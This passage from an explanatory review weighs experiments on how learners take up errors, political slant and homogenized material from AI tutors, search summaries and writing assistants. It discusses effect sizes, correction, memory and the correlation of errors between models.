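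Weijers and colleagues suggest that thinking a problem through with a partner matters more than the partner's accuracy. Their experiment gives only weak support for this, because the software gave GPT-4o the correct answer to each question and told it to explain that answer, so even a muddled explanation probably pointed towards the right option. The 40% in the warning came from the model's performance without the correct answers, when it got 59% of the questions right. Also, only about 90 explanations were wrong, so the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about ten points in later scores.

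The graders judged that in 6% of conversations the student accepted a wrong explanation and appeared to learn the concept incorrectly. That is roughly half of the 11% in which the AI got the key concept wrong, close to the estimate of 0.56 from the statistics experiment. The agreement may be luck, since only one grader read each conversation and had to infer what the student believed from what they typed. Still, many students evidently accepted a wrong explanation despite a blunt warning. The experiment can't show whether the warning helped, because it had no group that discussed the same questions without one.

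### Warnings, shorter replies and constant doubt

Nearly every chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a notice on 270 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The 252 who were present for the lessons practised systems of linear equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. In each of seven classes, twelve randomly chosen pupils saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes, while the others saw one that only asked them to read his messages carefully.

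Pupils who saw the warning asked Maddox, the character it was about, for 1.09 hints per step, against 0.75 for the others. They may have wanted a second hint to check the first, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all his hints in advance, so the experiment couldn't test whether warned pupils catch more errors. Many pupils also missed the final test because classes were cancelled.

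Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested changes to a chatbot's replies. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other sources more. This makes sense because a reader can find a gap in an argument by reading closely, but usually has to check another source to find a false fact. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt its incorrect replies, but had mixed effects on learning.

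If a chatbot expresses doubt in every reply, learners can't tell which replies are false. Suppose that 10 of its 100 replies are wrong, and its hedging leads a learner to ignore half of them at random. The learner avoids about 5 errors but also loses about 45 correct replies. A useful signal would have to appear mainly on the wrong replies, so the model would need some way to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that uncertainty signals need to be more credible, and that learners who give up on the chatbot need some other way to stay engaged.

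For now, Li suggests keeping such chatbots away from people who are meeting a concept for the first time, and introducing them once learners know the basics and are revising for a test. The evidence on prior knowledge supports this suggestion, but following it would rule out some of the uses for which people most want a tutor.

### When the correction comes later

A teacher can correct an error in the next lesson, but the correction may not fully undo its effect. A falsehood can keep shaping people's reasoning after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment, in which people read a report of an event such as a warehouse fire. They first read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and later that flammable liquids did not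 cause it. They then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

Researchers compare readers who saw a false cause and its correction with people who saw the false cause without a correction, and with people who never saw it. The correction usually makes readers rely on the false cause less, but they often still rely on it more than people who never saw it. This can happen even when readers remember the correction or when researchers have warned them that misinformation persists, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

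*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* gives several compatible explanations for why corrections can fail. If a correction rules out one cause of an event without supplying another, it leaves a gap in the reader's account that the old cause still fills. Readers may also remember the false statement but forget that it was marked as false. And since a correction often has to repeat the falsehood, it can make the falsehood more familiar, which people tend to take as a sign of truth.

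A correction in class therefore needs to give students the right explanation as well as withdraw the wrong one. If a lecturer only told students to ignore the Munich comments that misread the regression variable for children, the students would have no interpretation of the coefficient except the false one. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, draw the same lesson from earlier research, which found that people need a coherent alternative to replace the false account.

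Preparing learners for errors before they meet them may also help. *Vaccination against misinformation* found that this kind of preparation, called inoculation, reduced the continued influence effect of misinformation.

The strength of the effect in school subjects is less certain. Most of the experiments use invented events, whose causes readers can't work out for themselves. A pupil who learns why dividing x² = 3x by x loses a solution can put x = 0 into the equation and see that it works, and this check may displace the error more thoroughly than a retraction in a story. A false cause in a history lesson is much closer to the warehouse fire. The effect isn't confined to fiction, since researchers have also observed it with false beliefs about education. But it isn't universal. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections removed the influence of positive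 misinformation but left some influence of negative misinformation.

In the experiment reported in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), researchers deliberately exposed participants to a chatbot's errors. At the end, they told participants which statements had been inaccurate and gave them a "truth sandwich", a correction that puts the falsehood between two statements of the truth. Participants also received educational materials on health and nutrition and could ask the researchers questions. A student who gets a false reply from a chatbot at home receives none of this help, because nobody else knows about the error.

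### Delayed tests, children and passing errors on

Learners have to retain an error before they can repeat it in a forum answer, let alone in a textbook years later. The lesson experiments provide very little evidence on how long learners retain errors. Weijers and colleagues gave their final test immediately after the conversations, and Steinbach and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research.

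The closest evidence comes from research on eyewitness memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot interviewed witnesses and induced false memories on 36.4% of possible occasions. A week later the figure was 36.8%. In the control group, which had no chatbot, the figure rose from 10.8% to 20.4% in the same week, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 26 points to 16. The false memories from the chatbot didn't fade, but ordinary forgetting led the control group to make some of the same mistakes. Remembering a scene is also quite different from learning a rule, because a pupil will probably use the rule again and may find that it doesn't work.

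The benefits of using AI can fade quickly. In *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, students who used ChatGPT did better on the first quizzes than those who used their institution's resources, but the groups did not differ significantly in what they retained. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, in which a chatbot corrected false captions on photographs. This improved people's ability to tell true from false by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the improvement was gone a week later. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they discussed real and fake news with an AI. Accuracy rose by 21% while they had its help, but by the fourth week their unaided judgement of new items was 15.3% worse than at the start. The last two studies concern news rather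 than lessons, but they give little reason to expect that learners will develop a habit of checking just by using an AI that corrects them.

There is even less evidence about young children. Li's work covers adult learners, and the Tokyo pupils encountered no errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a trial in UK classrooms, can't show whether children adopt AI errors, because experts supervised the sessions with Google's LearnLM tutor. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites earlier research in which children trusted ChatGPT's breakdown of a multiplication because the steps looked logical, even though the answer was wrong. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that children can't tell whether a chatbot has made something up if it gives no explanation. The multiplication example suggests that an explanation can also make a false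 answer more convincing.

Planting errors in young children's lessons would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead study the errors that AI tutors already make, such as those of the voice tutor in the German Scratch lessons. They could test the same children a month later on the points the tutor got wrong, then correct any errors the children still believed.

These experiments give a rough idea of a, the share of learners who believe an error, but they did not test whether those learners pass it on, so they give no estimate of w, the number of copies each believer publishes. The two may not be independent. In the statistics experiment, undetected errors lowered learners' confidence, and people who feel unsure of a subject may be less inclined to explain it to others. If so, multiplying a by the publishing rate of ordinary learners would overstate the spread.

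A chain experiment could directly measure whether learners pass on AI errors. One group would study an AI-written lesson with a planted error and write explanations for a second group, which would learn only from those explanations and write its own for a third. Researchers would count how often the error survived each step and compare that with the rate for a human-written error of the same kind. They would also have to let some participants choose whether to write anything, because learners outside the laboratory may not pass a mistake on.

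## Experiments on whether learners take over AI slant

Checking the facts in a lesson can expose an error but not the lesson's framing. A pupil who knows little about the subject may adopt that framing along with the facts.

### Four accounts of the same events

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with 1,912 American adults. Everyone read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and the 1968 protests by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups. Those protests led to the first ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the text. One came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model to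 act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it survey answers typical of a liberal or a conservative.

After each text, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
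|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions vary between people. All three differences were statistically significant.

The best evidence that framing matters is the 0.31-point gap (roughly 0.4 standard deviations) between the liberal and conservative versions. The same model wrote both, and both were factually accurate, so the gap doesn't depend on how Wikipedia frames the events.

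The evidence for the default text is weaker. About 480 people read each version, so the overall difference of 0.10 is only slightly more than two standard errors. The default text had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives analyzed separately, but each group was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. The smallest significant effect within any group was 0.17.

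Shu and colleagues' Bayesian analysis also found moderate support for no effect within the groups. But with random assignment, the overall effect is roughly the average of the three groups' effects, so it can't be 0.10 if all three are zero. Either the default text had a small effect on at least some groups, or the overall result is partly due to chance.

The liberal version shifted all three groups by similar amounts. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, perhaps because the instructions clashed with the model's leaning. By default, GPT-4o also tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may lean differently.

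### What a tenth of a point means

The default text makes very little difference to an individual reader. A randomly chosen reader of that text would have a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts had the same effect.

The same shift can matter more across a population. If opinions follow a bell curve, shifting everyone's by 0.14 standard deviations would move up to 5.6% of people from one side of an issue to the other, such as from opposing a strike to supporting it. This assumes that the effect is real and lasts.

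The average shift across readers also depends on whether they all read the same account. Suppose a hundred history books have equal readerships and each shifts its readers by 0.1 points in a random direction. The shifts mostly cancel, so the average across all readers is typically about 0.01 points. If everyone reads one model's account instead, the average shift is 0.1 points, even though no reader is influenced more than before. The shifts from real textbooks cancel less because textbook authors copy one another and follow the same syllabuses.

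The researchers deliberately chose little-known events. In Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell says that famous events, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have produced no effect, because many people already hold firm views about them. This choice limits what the experiment shows about adults' political opinions in general, but many school topics are new to pupils.

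### Wikipedia as a baseline

Wikipedia has its own framing, so the experiment can't show that the default AI text is slanted and Wikipedia is neutral. Every group read a text, so there was no baseline to show whether GPT-4o may have made readers more liberal or Wikipedia may have made them more conservative.

The comparison still helps show what happens when someone replaces Wikipedia with a chatbot. The two sources also differ in how readers can challenge them. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) contrasts Wikipedia's transparent editing with the opaque development of chatbots. A reader who objects to a Wikipedia article's emphasis can see who introduced it and try to change it.

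### Clearer writing may carry the framing too

AI text may also influence readers more because it is easier to read. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people remembered more facts from the AI summaries than from Wikipedia (d = 0.48). This paper and the opinion study almost certainly describe the same experiment, so they don't count as independent evidence. Both have the same final sample size, two events, four versions and ethics approval number.

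The same paper reports a separate study of 193 people, in which ChatGPT's summary had an equally large advantage over a blog post by experts. But the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers before it wrote the summary. The larger experiment is the fairer test because readers could answer the questions from any of the four versions.

The AI summaries had shorter sentences and scored as more readable than the Wikipedia texts, which could help readers absorb the framing along with the facts. Readability is also a possible explanation for the default text's effect, since a clear account of why workers went on strike might win more sympathy than a dense one with the same slant. Readers of the conservative version tended to remember slightly more than readers of the liberal one, yet their opinions moved less, so recall can't be the whole explanation.

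The better recall in the history experiment may not extend to other ways of learning. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which those who learned from AI summaries remembered less than those who used web search. People who search have to read several sources and combine them, while everyone in the history experiment received a finished text. The advice that people wrote after using AI was also shorter, less factual and more alike.

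### A summary above the search results

Pupils who look something up often see an AI summary before any of the pages it draws on. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word GPT-4o summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, and the rest saw no summary.

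The summaries moved attitudes towards the side they favoured by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation. They contained only information already in the results, so the effect came from selecting and repeating some of it. However, some of the material was false, as the researchers had to tell participants afterwards, so the experiment did not test framing alone.

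Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle. The benefit summaries persuaded people more if they knew less about the topic, which suggests beginners may be more open to slant as well as less able to notice errors.

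### Slanted suggestions while writing

The largest shifts in opinion came when people wrote with AI. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments on this in *Science Advances*, under the title *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. Some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words, written by GPT-3.5 to favour testing, and could accept each one with a keypress.

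On a five-point scale, people who received the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less. Writing alongside the suggestions therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

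The second experiment is stronger evidence that individuals' opinions changed, because the researchers had measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting by people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who were shown slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not move.

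Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall.

Few participants noticed the slant. Three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an earlier co-writing experiment in which most participants also did not notice that the AI was biased.

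The half-point shift isn't directly comparable to the tenth of a point in the history experiment, because the writing assistant argued for one side and the default history text did not. But a pupil who writes an essay with a slanted assistant may both adopt its view and produce a text that repeats it. Just reading AI text can have a similar effect on what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with simulated social media in which AI summaries of a discussion made users' comments closer in meaning to those summaries.

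### Labels and warnings

Telling readers that AI wrote a text seems to do little to protect them. In the history experiment, half the participants were told whether AI or a human wrote their text, but this made no significant difference to how many facts people remembered from the AI summaries. Karell and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper on opinions by Gallegos and others, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. The mock search pages labeled their summaries "AI Overview", but the summaries still changed attitudes.

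Labelling text as AI-written may be no more effective against errors than against slant. In an experiment reported in Kohno's *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), people watched a video of a road accident and then read an AI summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary remembered the accident less accurately than those who read a correct one. Medical Insider's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026) reports that this happened whether readers thought a human or an AI had written the summary.

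The second autocomplete experiment tested more specific warnings. The researchers told some people before they wrote that the suggestions were biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group shifted less than people who got no warning. Even a reader who takes a warning seriously may not know how to correct for the slant, because warnings and labels don't supply the facts the text left out. Reading a second account with a different emphasis might help more, but these experiments didn't test that.

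### AI summaries that reduce slant

AI can also make a text less partisan. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets and had three AI browsers summarise each one. On average, the browsers toned down the slant in 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Of the 8,381 neutral articles, 94.7% received neutral summaries. On average, then, each browser reduced the slant of about 1,650 articles and added slant to about 440.

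The browsers toned down praise of Republicans in 41% of cases and criticism of them in 23%. This doesn't necessarily favour Democrats overall, because the sample contained five times as many articles critical of Republicans as favourable to them, so the browsers softened more criticism than praise in total. The effect on any one reader depends on which articles they ask the browser to summarise.

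A language model judged the slant, so it could have rated a summary as neutral when it shared the summariser's leaning. Removing strong language can also be a form of framing. The browsers reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it. A history of child labour in the mills might give a milder impression of the factory owners if its anger were reduced in the same way.

The audit measured the texts, not their effect on readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), 176 conservatives read original articles and versions AI had rewritten to remove bias. They didn't see significantly less anti-conservative bias in the rewritten versions. The paper still concludes that such rewriting can make readers more receptive to news from the other side.

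These findings are compatible with the history experiment. A browser summarises an article whose author has already made most of the choices about what to include, whereas GPT-4o had to make those choices when it wrote about the strike. A teacher who asks AI to shorten a textbook chapter may therefore get less new slant than one who asks it to write a lesson from scratch, though no experiment here compared the two.

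### How long the effects last

Participants in the history experiment gave their opinions and took a recall test straight after each text, and half the participants in the search experiment finished within about four and a half minutes. The autocomplete researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task and again shortly after it, but not later. None of these experiments shows whether learners still hold the new opinion a week later or by the time they publish anything.

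Karell suggests that small effects could add up over many uses of a chatbot. Suppose each text shifts a reader by 0.1 points, and a fraction f of the accumulated shift remains when the next one arrives. After many texts with the same slant, the total shift approaches 0.1/(1 − f). That is 0.1 points if nothing remains between texts, 0.2 if half remains, and 1 if nine-tenths remains. The 1-point figure is probably too high, because readers who already agree with a text have less room to shift toward it.

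Laboratory evidence suggests that repeated exposure can have some cumulative effect. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI's answer after each judgement. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. Judging faces is very different from learning history, but the same method would work for lessons. Researchers could estimate f by giving pupils a term of lessons with a consistent slant, measuring their opinions before each new lesson, and measuring them again some months after the last one.

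## Comparisons of AI-written and human-written teaching material

A lesson can be accurate and fair but almost identical to every other lesson on its subject. Researchers measure this homogenization by comparing hundreds of AI-written pieces with what people wrote for the same purpose. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), Tan, Nam and colleagues did this for maths problems and comments on pupils' essays.

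### Maths problems and essay comments

The human maths problems came from Illustrative Mathematics, an openly available American school curriculum. The researchers took practice problems from 20 units, from grade 6 (age 11 or 12) to second-year algebra, and removed duplicates and any problem that needed a picture or table, which left 1,477. The human comments came from 61 experienced English teachers, who wrote 3,021 comments on 448 essays.

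Six models then did the same work: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and four models from the Llama and Qwen families, which anyone can download. For each maths request, the model received a summary of a unit and had to write one practice problem. For each feedback request, it received the assignment and a pupil's essay.

The researchers also made a masked copy of every text, because two problems that differ only in their numbers offer a pupil little variety. In the maths problems, software replaced each name, number and variable with a general label such as "whole number". In the comments, it replaced quotations from the essay and any wording the teacher or model had suggested.

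### Measuring variety

Tan and colleagues measured variety in three ways, which these invented problems illustrate:

1. Solve 3x + 5 = 20.
2. Solve 4x + 7 = 31.
3. Triple a number, add 5 and you get 20. What is the number?
4. Sam solved 3x + 5 = 20 and got x = 15. What did he do wrong?

A score called Self-BLEU measures word overlap by counting the runs of one, two or three words that each pair of texts shares. Problems 1 and 2 overlap only partly as printed but are identical once the numbers are masked.

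To measure similarity of meaning, a program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Problems 1 and 3 should score as similar because they describe the same equation, even though they share few words.

The last measure is the kind of work a text requires of the pupil. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, sorted the maths problems into nine task types. The first three problems shown above require the pupil to compute an answer, while the one about Sam requires the pupil to analyse someone's reasoning. The model also sorted the comments by the type of revision they called for and by their wording. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 88% to 96% of the cases the researchers checked by hand.

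### More computation and more corrections

On average, word overlap was 78% higher in the AI material than in the human material, and similarity of meaning was 51% higher. These averages combine maths and feedback, with and without masking. In the published scores for maths, masking cut the gap in word overlap from 108% to 43%, because much of the variety in the human material came from names and numbers, while the models kept reusing the same ones. In feedback, masking widened the gap slightly, from 77% to 84%.

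The kinds of work differed too. A comment can belong to more than one of these categories:

| Type of material | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems that ask for a computation | 49% | 81% |
| Comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Comments that ask for more text | 18% | 28% |
| Comments worded as corrections | 25% | 56% |
| Comments worded as commands | 47% | 73% |

About another 15% of the AI maths problems required pupils to construct something routine, such as a graph or an equation. Problems like the one about Sam made up less than 1%. Compared with teachers, the models also wrote fewer comments that prompted pupils to connect their ideas, explain why a point matters or judge whether an argument works.

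The models therefore exaggerated what people already did most. If they had only learned the frequencies in the human material, computation would have stayed at 49%. Tan and colleagues suggest that training after the first stage favours typical answers. For example, if a model gives one kind of problem a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and further training in effect squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, they become 0.69 and 0.31. Another possibility is that ordinary worksheets on the web contain much more computation than Illustrative Mathematics does, and the models accurately reproduce that higher proportion. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

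### Asking for more variety

The researchers tried two requests for more variety to see whether either would fix this. One asked for 20 possible responses, with an estimate of how probable each was. The other asked for 20 responses that "represent diverse instructional values".

Measured by text alone, Gemini's masked maths problems from the second request were about as varied as the human-written problems in the curriculum. They scored 0.600 for word overlap and 0.464 for similarity of meaning, against 0.602 and 0.479 for the human problems.

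But across the models, the share of problems that required computation fell only from 81% to 64%, and the shares that required pupils to analyse, connect or create hardly changed. The models mostly changed the wording and numbers but kept the same kinds of task. In feedback, mechanical fixes fell by only 9% and commands by only 8%.

One example comes from an essay on censorship, in an assignment where the gap between people and models was especially large. Of nine sample comments that Gemini wrote when asked for variety, five corrected the spelling of "separate". Teachers commenting on the same essay asked the pupil what exactly the problem was and pointed out that one line undercut the argument before it.

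Further training did not help much either. The researchers trained the two smallest models on about half of the human material. One method trained them to imitate the human texts, and the other to prefer a human text to an AI one. Computing and constructing still made up 96% of the maths problems. After the models were trained to imitate teachers' comments, 41.5% of the comments they wrote contained questions, compared with 27% in the training material, but they relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?". Only about three-quarters of the models' comments passed checks for accuracy and relevance. Larger models might learn more from the same examples, but the study didn't test this.

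### Is the human material a fair standard?

The maths comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each direct request asked for one problem, and the model could not see the problems it had already written, while the curriculum's writers could see theirs and had good reason to avoid repetition. A fairer comparison would use several hundred teachers who each write one problem for the same unit, and many of them would probably choose a routine computation.

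The direct requests resemble many teachers separately asking a chatbot for a problem. A teacher who wants a whole worksheet would ask for twenty at once, so the results from the variety requests are a better guide to that case. This problem affects the feedback comparison less, because the comments came from 61 different people. The gap there was still large, at 84% for masked word overlap and 54% for masked similarity of meaning.

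The human material isn't typical either. Tan and colleagues chose the curriculum partly for its quality, and they recruited the teachers through training programmes on writing instruction. More than 49% of an ordinary teacher's worksheet may be computation, in which case AI would change less than the table suggests. On the other hand, a single curriculum can't show how much textbooks differ from one another, and the researchers had to drop problems that included pictures, some of which may have required pupils to match a graph to an equation. They acknowledge that their human material was itself narrow, with nearly half of it being routine work.

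### Explanations and examples

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, looked at explanations by asking leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. Euclid multiplied together any list of primes and added 1, which gives a number that none of the listed primes divides. Euler later showed that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 and so on, over all the primes, grows without limit. This also proves that there are infinitely many primes, and it shows pupils that primes are fairly common, which Euclid's proof doesn't.

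Kirsten and colleagues did not compare the models with teachers or textbooks, many of which probably also give only Euclid's proof. They found that models can often give more varied answers than they do by default. When the researchers asked ten times for a text about a well-known member of some profession, the models named an average of 1.9 to 4 different people, depending on the model. The models named more when the researchers explicitly asked for alternatives. But a pupil who has received a correct proof may not know that there are others to ask for.

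Switching to a different chatbot may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. In the larger collection these requests came from, 23.6% involved explaining a concept. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two of Alibaba's models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

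These scores make the models look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers from 43 of the same models and selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.71 between two models may mean only that both answered the question. Some of the similarity between models remains after this correction, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

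Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected newer answers from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human metaphors in a small pilot but left out the results because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions. Such a baseline may get harder to collect as more people write with AI.

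The study of teaching material is less open to this criticism because it compared AI and human texts written for the same tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that asking for startling or unusual metaphors made the answers far more varied as measured by their embeddings, but raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### Claims compared with web search

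A history or science lesson also depends on which facts it includes. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Software split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims for each topic, which gives less weight to claims that hardly ever appear. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different claims, the effective number is

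D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ten equally common claims give D = 10. If one claim makes up 91% of the total and the other nine make up 1% each, D is only about 1.6, because a reader would nearly always see the same claim.

The best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the top 40 pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the method underestimates the variety of the search results. However, variety increased from older to newer models in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. The models also made more varied claims with retrieval than without it. Wright and colleagues warn that this advantage could disappear if AI text comes to dominate the pages that models retrieve.

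The measure doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, so a web page full of mistakes counts as extra variety. No single learner reads 40 pages or words a question in 200 ways, so the figures are better suited to comparing what many learners would encounter between them. Some of those learners may find their own country described from an outside perspective. For five of the eight countries the researchers checked, the models' claims about local people and events reflected the English Wikipedia more than the one in the local language. The researchers asked their questions in English, so a pupil who asks in another language might get different answers.

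### Essays revised by AI

AI also changes the work learners hand in, which may later reach the web. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays in three ways: with a general request to improve the essay, with a request for a stronger argument that included counterarguments, and with permission to rewrite the essay freely. GPT-5 then scored every version.

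Average quality rose from 2.69 to between 4.23 and 4.74 on a six-point scale. Essays also became much more alike in how well their paragraphs were connected, with the variance of this score falling by 68% to 78%. When the request was simply to improve the essay, the weakest third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12.

After revision, the essays differed more in how many viewpoints they included and how they handled them. Variance in depth of argument fell by about half after the two general requests but rose by 89% when the model was asked to strengthen the argument. A teacher who lets pupils revise with AI could therefore preserve more of the differences between their essays by having them ask for something specific.

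The title asks about student thinking, but no students took part. The researchers sent existing essays to the model and accepted all its changes, whereas a real student might reject half of them. The scores may also exaggerate the loss of variety. If GPT-5 gives about 4 to any essay with tidy links between paragraphs, the scores will be similar even if the essays still connect their ideas in different ways. It is also not obvious that a class is worse off when every essay is coherent than when a third of them are not.

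### When a second source helps

Similarity between sources matters most when a learner checks one against another. A second source can expose an error in the first only if it doesn't contain the same error, so ten sources that tend to share errors are less useful for catching mistakes than ten whose errors are unrelated.

A formula from survey statistics gives the number they are worth. Suppose each of n sources is wrong on a share p of questions, and the errors of any two sources have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong together. The share of sources that are wrong then varies from question to question with variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For k independent sources the variance would be p(1 − p)/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

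k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this derivation for sets of AI answers that vote on a solution. With ten sources and ρ = 0.5, k is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more sources hardly helps, because k cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Suppose a pupil checks one chatbot's answers against another's, and each chatbot is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, the second is wrong in 10% of the cases where the first is wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second is wrong in 55% of those cases. On true-or-false questions, two wrong answers always match, so the pupil would see the chatbots agree in most cases where the first is wrong.

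Correlations of this size occur between models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the same texts and found that they were worth about two independent judges, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent ones. But the 0.52 is the correlation between the models' answers, which would be fairly high even for excellent models because they would agree on the truth.

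Neither paper tested lessons, and the studies of variety above did not measure ρ. Similar text doesn't necessarily mean correlated errors, since a hundred copies of Euclid's proof are all alike and all correct. The danger is that every model tends to give the same flawed explanation. Textbooks that copy from one another also have correlated errors, as in the fox terrier example. Without a value of ρ for textbooks, it isn't clear that pupils had more independent sources before AI.

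### Is sameness always bad?

Many school systems deliberately give every pupil the same material. If a whole country uses one textbook, its pupils have a single source, so ten partly independent AI lessons would be an improvement by the formula. The loss is greater where AI replaces lessons that many teachers would have written separately.

However, a curriculum shared across schools can still give each pupil a wide range of work. Every class that uses Illustrative Mathematics gets the same problems, but about half of those problems require something other than computation. If these teachers instead asked the six models directly for worksheets, each class might get a different one, but on nearly all of them four-fifths of the problems would be computations. Comparing worksheets between schools would not reveal that each pupil was getting a narrower range of work.

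A single good explanation may also be better than several poor ones. Suppose a standard explanation works for 80% of pupils, and each of two alternatives works for 60%, independently of the other. A pupil who sees only one explanation is more likely to understand the standard one, but a pupil who sees both alternatives has an 84% chance of understanding at least one. Variety therefore helps in this example only if the pupil sees both alternatives. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often the right one, and see more reason for concern when people are learning or exploring, or when very many users receive the same answer.

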